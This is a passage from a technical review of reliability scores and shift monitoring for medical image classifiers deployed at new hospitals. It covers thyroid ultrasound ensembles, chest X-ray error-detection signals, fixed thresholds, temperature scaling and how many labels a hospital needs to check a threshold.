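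Replacing scores by ranks within each group discards useful information when error rates differ between groups. If blurred photographs really do produce more errors, a score should rate them as less reliable, but ranking within groups removes this difference. Whether ranks are appropriate depends on how a hospital will use the score. Only the ranking within clinics matters if each clinic reviews its own least confident cases, but if one team reviews cases from all clinics, the test data should contain each clinic's cases in the proportions the team will see.

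### What would a fair test of SUDO and check models need?

The benchmarks by Jaeger, Liang, Li, Movahhedrad and their colleagues, by Shin and Kim, and by Gogulapati do not include SUDO or check models. These benchmarks mostly test scores that a fixed classifier can compute for one image at a time, without further training. Chen and colleagues did compare check models with softmax confidence, but the two methods did not have equal access to the target images.

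A fair test would give every method the same unlabelled target images. It should include confidence scores from both the original classifier and one adapted to those images. Otherwise, a check model could do better only because it used the new hospital's data. Researchers should also choose all settings without target labels. They could evaluate each method both on the images it used and on new ones from the same hospital, since a hospital may want to score later patients without retraining.

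The methods should also use equal amounts of computation. CANARY adds about 50 microseconds per image, while a self-training ensemble may train five networks over five rounds. A fair baseline for that ensemble would be the average confidence of a deep ensemble that uses the same amount of computation. SUDO needs less computation if it trains logistic regressions on stored features, so a smaller deep ensemble would be a fair baseline for it.

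All methods should accept the same share of cases, such as the 80% with the highest scores, which requires no target labels. With SUDO, the cut-off will often fall inside a score interval. Researchers can then calculate the expected number of errors from accepting cases in that interval at random, as Gogulapati did for tied scores. They should also test SUDO with and without a check that its sign agrees with the prediction.

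The test needs enough errors to tell the methods apart. Suppose two methods each accept 1,600 of 2,000 cases, and 1,400 of these are accepted by both. Their error counts can differ only on the 200 cases that each method accepts alone. If these include 40 errors for one method and 24 for the other, the difference is 16 errors, or one percentage point in selective risk. The standard error is about √(40 + 24) = 8 errors, so the difference is only just distinguishable from chance.

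Researchers should apply every method to the same deployed classifier's predictions. If a check model is more accurate than that classifier, they should also report how well it does as a replacement. The target data should include images from new cameras, distorted images and changes in how common each class is, since a benchmark made only of distorted images would not show how badly SUDO and feature matching cope when a disease becomes rarer.

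## How well do reliability scores work at a new hospital?

Many selective prediction benchmarks use photographs of animals and everyday objects. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared nine confidence scores on six medical image datasets, including slides of colon tissue, chest X-rays and photographs of the retina. No score consistently beat softmax confidence. Ensembles made the classifiers slightly more accurate, but their confidence scores did not reliably separate errors from correct predictions any better. Trust Score did well on some datasets and poorly on two where the network's features separated the classes less cleanly.

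Softmax confidence was only a moderately good score. Its failure AUROC was above 0.75 on every dataset, but when Bernhardt and colleagues set the threshold so that 20% of correct predictions would be falsely flagged, it still missed many errors on most datasets. They also mainly tested classifiers on images from the same source as the training data, although the colon slides came from different clinical centres. Two studies from 2026 tested classifiers on images from other hospitals.

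### An ensemble for thyroid ultrasound

In July 2026, Sadib and colleagues tested whether disagreement among five networks could identify unreliable classifications of thyroid nodules. Disagreement between networks was among the best warnings of a failed organ outline, but here it was the weakest of three scores. The table gives the results on the source collection, where lower is better:

| Score | AURC | AUGRC |
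|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability of the average prediction | 0.031 | 0.023 |
| Variance of the five predictions | 0.036 | 0.026 |
| Disagreement (entropy of the average minus average entropy) | 0.045 | 0.030 |

The ensemble added little. A single network with softmax confidence as the score had an average AURC of 0.032. The researchers report this comparison only for the source collection, so it is unclear whether disagreement becomes more useful under shift.

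They kept disagreement as their main score because they had set out to test it. Their system sends an image to a radiologist if disagreement is above a cut-off or if the probability of malignancy is neither low nor high. Otherwise, it suggests no biopsy if the probability is low and recommends a biopsy if it is high. They chose the probability cut-offs on labelled source images, aiming for at least 98% of the "no biopsy" nodules to be benign and at least 95% of the "biopsy" nodules to be malignant.

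They then applied the system unchanged to 614 images from another collection. The table shows two versions, which differ in how many source images the disagreement cut-off was meant to let through:

| Source images meant to pass | No biopsy | Biopsy | Malignant among "biopsy" | Sent to a radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 94 | 72 (76.6%) | 514 (83.7%) |
| 80% | 6 | 221 | 138 (62.4%) | 387 (63.0%) |

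The stricter version let through only 20.5% of the new images instead of 50%, and its biopsy recommendations were still far below the 95% target. The looser version would save the radiologists 127 images but add 127 biopsy recommendations, 61 of them for benign nodules. All six nodules in the "no biopsy" group were benign, but with so few cases, the true benign share could be as low as 54%.

Accuracy fell partly because 71% of the source nodules were malignant, compared with only 38% of the new ones. On source images, the looser version recommended a biopsy for 80% of malignant nodules and 10% of benign ones. With the same rates in the new collection, about 83% of its recommendations would have been for malignant nodules. The actual figure was 62% because the system was worse at telling malignant nodules from benign ones in the new collection, where it recommended a biopsy for only 58% of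 malignant nodules and for 22% of benign ones.

### Three warning signals for chest X-rays

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (November 2026) compared reliability scores directly at new hospitals in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested both on X-rays from other NIH patients, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each model classified up to 12 findings per X-ray, such as a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart, for a total of 303,768 decisions per model.

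Each finding had its own threshold, tuned on NIH data, and the model flagged the finding when its score was above that threshold. The researchers tested three signals:

- The margin is the distance between the finding's logit and the logit of its threshold. It takes the place of softmax confidence, which would measure the distance from a probability of 0.5 even when the threshold is elsewhere.
- Mirror agreement is a simple form of test-time augmentation. It is high when the X-ray and its mirror image get similar probabilities.
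- Saliency concentration comes from a saliency map, which shows how much each part of the image contributed to the prediction. It is the share of the contribution that lies inside the chest, divided by the share of the image that the chest occupies. If 90% of the contribution lies in a chest that fills 60% of the image, the value is 1.5.

The next table gives the failure AUROC for flagged findings, where an error is a false positive. The researchers used a logistic regression fitted on NIH patients to combine the scores.

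| Model and hospital | Margin | Mirror agreement | Saliency | Margin and mirror | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, NIH | 0.646 | 0.549 | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.648 |
| DenseNet, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.616 | 0.487 | 0.625 | 0.616 |
| DenseNet, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.489 | 0.618 | 0.669 | 0.646 |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.660 | 0.579 | 0.524 | 0.661 | 0.661 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.612 | 0.536 | 0.664 | 0.668 |
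| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.550 | 0.522 | 0.676 | 0.678 |

The margin was the best single score in five of the six rows. Adding mirror agreement improved results slightly at Stanford but worsened them slightly in Hanoi. The Stanford gains could be due to chance, since the two models raised only 480 and 679 flags there. Mirroring is a weak test because the networks had seen mirrored X-rays in training and had learned to give them similar scores to the originals. Changing the contrast or sharpness might reveal more about a new scanner.

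Saliency maps added almost nothing. Chapagai and colleagues rule out a gain of more than 0.011 at any hospital for a detector fitted on NIH data. For the DenseNet in Hanoi, the maps made error detection worse. The regression gave concentration a negative weight because, at NIH, flags with maps concentrated on the chest were slightly more often wrong after accounting for the other two scores, but in Hanoi such flags were more often right. Refitting the regression with labels from Hanoi made the weight positive but did not clearly improve error detection.

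A plausible map is weak evidence that a prediction is correct. The map shows which parts of the image supported the network's answer, and a confident false positive also has strong support from some part of the chest. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, saw this with a DenseNet used to detect pneumothorax (air around the lung). The map centred on the upper right lung in 15 of the network's 18 confident correct detections and in all eight of its confident false positives.

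Neither chest X-ray study tested SUDO, so the studies don't show whether it would have found more of these errors than the margin did. SUDO's medical results come from other models and data.

### What happened to fixed thresholds

The chest X-ray models still ranked patients well at the new hospitals. For the eight findings labelled at Stanford, the DenseNet's average AUC was 0.857 at NIH and 0.824 at Stanford. In Hanoi, the average AUC for ten findings was higher than at NIH, probably because radiologists labelled the Hanoi images, while software extracted the NIH labels from written reports.

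The NIH thresholds worked much less well at Stanford. The DenseNet detected 42% of edema cases (fluid in the lungs) at NIH but only one of 121 (0.8%) at Stanford, where the transformer detected none. Yet the AUCs for edema at Stanford were 0.83 for the DenseNet and 0.76 for the transformer, so a lower threshold would have found many of these patients. For other findings, the share of cases detected rose. The transformer detected 50% of atelectasis cases (collapsed lung tissue) at NIH and 70% at Stanford.

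A misplaced threshold can also distort the margin. If the threshold for edema is too high, every X-ray without an edema flag has a score far below it and looks like a confident negative. The order of these X-rays doesn't change, but as a group they look safer than unflagged X-rays for other findings. This may partly explain why the margin was worse at detecting missed findings at Stanford. Its failure AUROC for unflagged findings there was 0.70 for the DenseNet and 0.59 for the transformer, compared with more than 0.8 for both models at NIH and in Hanoi.

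A fixed threshold failed in the opposite direction on eye photographs. Sourav, Miti and Mony (2026), in *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation*, trained a system on photographs from Bangladesh and tested it on 800 from another collection, 80 of which showed glaucoma. The system found 76 of the 80 cases but correctly cleared only 41% of the other eyes, compared with 93% on the source data. It would have referred about 500 of the 800 eyes, only 15% of them correctly.

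Recalibration on source data can make a fixed confidence cut-off less safe. Zhang and colleagues trained two networks on X-rays from Stanford and tested them on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from another hospital system. The networks were underconfident on the 202 source validation images, so temperature scaling gave temperatures between 0.75 and 0.82, which raised their confidence. After scaling, the average confidence of wrong predictions at the new hospital rose for both networks and both diseases, for instance from 0.72 to 0.76 for one network on fluid around the lungs, while the ECE barely changed.

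Temperatures below 1 always raise confidence, so more errors pass a fixed cut-off. At a temperature of 0.75, a confidence of 0.85 becomes 0.91 and passes a cut-off of 0.90. The temperatures are also uncertain. If 3.5% of the 202 images showed a pneumothorax, the share that Zhang and colleagues give for the source data, each temperature for that disease depends on only about seven positive cases.

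### Does a shift alarm mean that the model got worse?

A hospital could also monitor its incoming images and call in clinicians when the data change. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether such alarms indicate harm. They ran two public chest X-ray models, trained on different hospitals' images, on altered NIH images. They altered the images in 30 ways, using ten kinds of change, such as blur, noise, rotation and brightness, at three strengths each.

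One monitor used the models' internal features, reduced to their 64 main directions of variation, and the other used the logits for five findings. Each monitor compared 200 reference images with 200 incoming ones and raised an alarm when the two sets differed more than would be expected if the 400 images were regrouped at random.

The most informative test was a control that changed the features but not the predictions. The last layer of each model computes its outputs as

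z = Wh + b

where h is the list of features, W contains the weights and b is a constant. If Wδ = 0, then adding δ to the features leaves every output unchanged. For a simple example, suppose a network has one output, 2h₁ + h₂. Raising h₁ by 1 and lowering h₂ by 2 changes the features but not the output. The real models had 1,024 features and 18 outputs, so there were more than 1,000 independent directions of this kind.

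Badea and colleagues moved the features of all the images along one such direction, by three distances in each model. The feature monitor raised an alarm in all six cases, and the output monitor raised none. The feature alarms were correct in that the features had changed, but the models were exactly as accurate as before.

Real scanners are unlikely to change only the features that a model ignores, but for a typical artificial image change, about 87% of the features' movement (in squared distance) was in directions that did not affect the five logits. Across all the changes and both models, the feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%.

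A feature monitor can also miss harmful changes. In a later experiment with two other models, the researchers added the same constant to all the logits. This worsened the Brier score, but the feature monitor never raised an alarm. The output monitor raised one for the two larger constants in both models.

### Which signal predicts harm?

The researchers then used the size of each signal to predict how much a model's performance would drop. They fitted the relationship on one model and nine kinds of image change, then tested it on the other model and the tenth kind. The table shows the prediction error divided by the error of a simple guess, which is the average drop across the other nine kinds of change. Values below 1 are better than the guess.

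| Signal | Rise in Brier score | Loss of AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Change in mean probability | 0.46 | 1.63 |
| Distance between probability distributions | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Distance between logit distributions | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Change in mean features | 1.04 | 0.60 |
| Distance between feature distributions | 1.11 | 0.57 |

Mean probability was the best predictor of Brier harm, partly because of how the Brier score is calculated. If a model's average probability matches the true share of positive cases, adding d to every probability raises the Brier score by d², so a shift of 0.1 adds 0.01. The same shift doesn't change the order of the patients, so it doesn't change the AUC. This helps explain why mean probability was worse than the simple guess at predicting the loss of AUC.

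A feature signal ranked best for AUC, but only slightly ahead of two output signals, and the researchers did not test whether the difference was significant. A hospital that monitored only the distribution of the output probabilities would have beaten the simple guess on both measures.

Mean probability may work less well at a real hospital. The artificial changes altered the images but not the patients, so the share of patients with each disease stayed the same. If more patients at a new hospital have fluid around their lungs, a good model's mean probability should rise, and it would be a mistake to treat that rise as a sign that the model has become less accurate.

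Both models also fell short of the study's minimum average AUC of 0.75, scoring 0.733 and 0.714. The protocol had no plan for this case, and the researchers kept both models and disclosed the decision. The control with unchanged outputs does not depend on the models' accuracy, because it follows from the algebra of the last layer, but the predictions of harm could differ with better models.

The two later models had AUCs of 0.765 and 0.772, and the control again produced six feature alarms and no output alarms. Mean probability again gave the best estimate of Brier harm, with a relative error of 0.40. Both feature signals also beat the simple guess, with relative errors of 0.54 and 0.59, so their failure with the first two models may not be general. However, the last layers of the later models were trained on images from the same NIH collection, so these models were not tested at a new hospital.

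### Sending cases to a clinician

A hospital needs a score for each prediction to choose which images a clinician should review. If the cut-off for that score comes from another hospital, the workload can be far from what was planned, as the thyroid results show. The hospital can avoid this by ranking its own unlabelled images and sending, for example, the least confident half to a clinician. This controls the workload, but not the error rate among the predictions the hospital accepts.

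In Hanoi, the DenseNet raised 1,160 flags, of which 656 were false. Suppose the hospital accepts half of them and a radiologist checks the other 580. The number of false flags that remain among the accepted half depends on how the hospital chooses:

| Flags accepted without review | False flags among them |
|---|---|
| A random half | 328 |
| The half with the highest saliency concentration | 292 |
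| The half with the largest margin | 244 |

The margin is useful, but 42% of the flags it would accept are false. The network also missed 985 findings in the same X-rays, about two thirds of those present, and a radiologist who checked only the flagged findings could overlook them.

If clinicians review only uncertain cases, the labels from their reviews won't cover confident errors. To find those errors, clinicians also have to check a random sample of the accepted predictions.

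A small sample can reveal a badly misplaced threshold. About 17% of the Stanford X-rays showed edema, so a random sample of 60 would contain about ten cases. If the DenseNet still detected 42% of edema cases at Stanford, the chance of it missing all ten would be only 0.4%.

Showing that a threshold is safe takes more labels. If 59 randomly chosen accepted predictions contain no errors, the hospital can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 5%. But a system with a true error rate of 2% would pass this test only 30% of the time. If the test instead used 181 labelled predictions and allowed up to four errors, the same system would pass about 70% of the time. These numbers apply to one threshold chosen before the labels are known. A hospital that tries many thresholds on the same sample and keeps the best one needs a stricter test.

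Choosing a new threshold can be even harder when few cases lie near it. Sadib and colleagues repeated their procedure on five splits of the source data, using 400 labelled images each time to set the thresholds. The predicted probability of cancer below which the system suggested no biopsy ranged from 0.01 to 0.38, partly because some samples contained few nodules with a low predicted probability. The system sent between 23% and 39% of source images to a radiologist, depending on the split.
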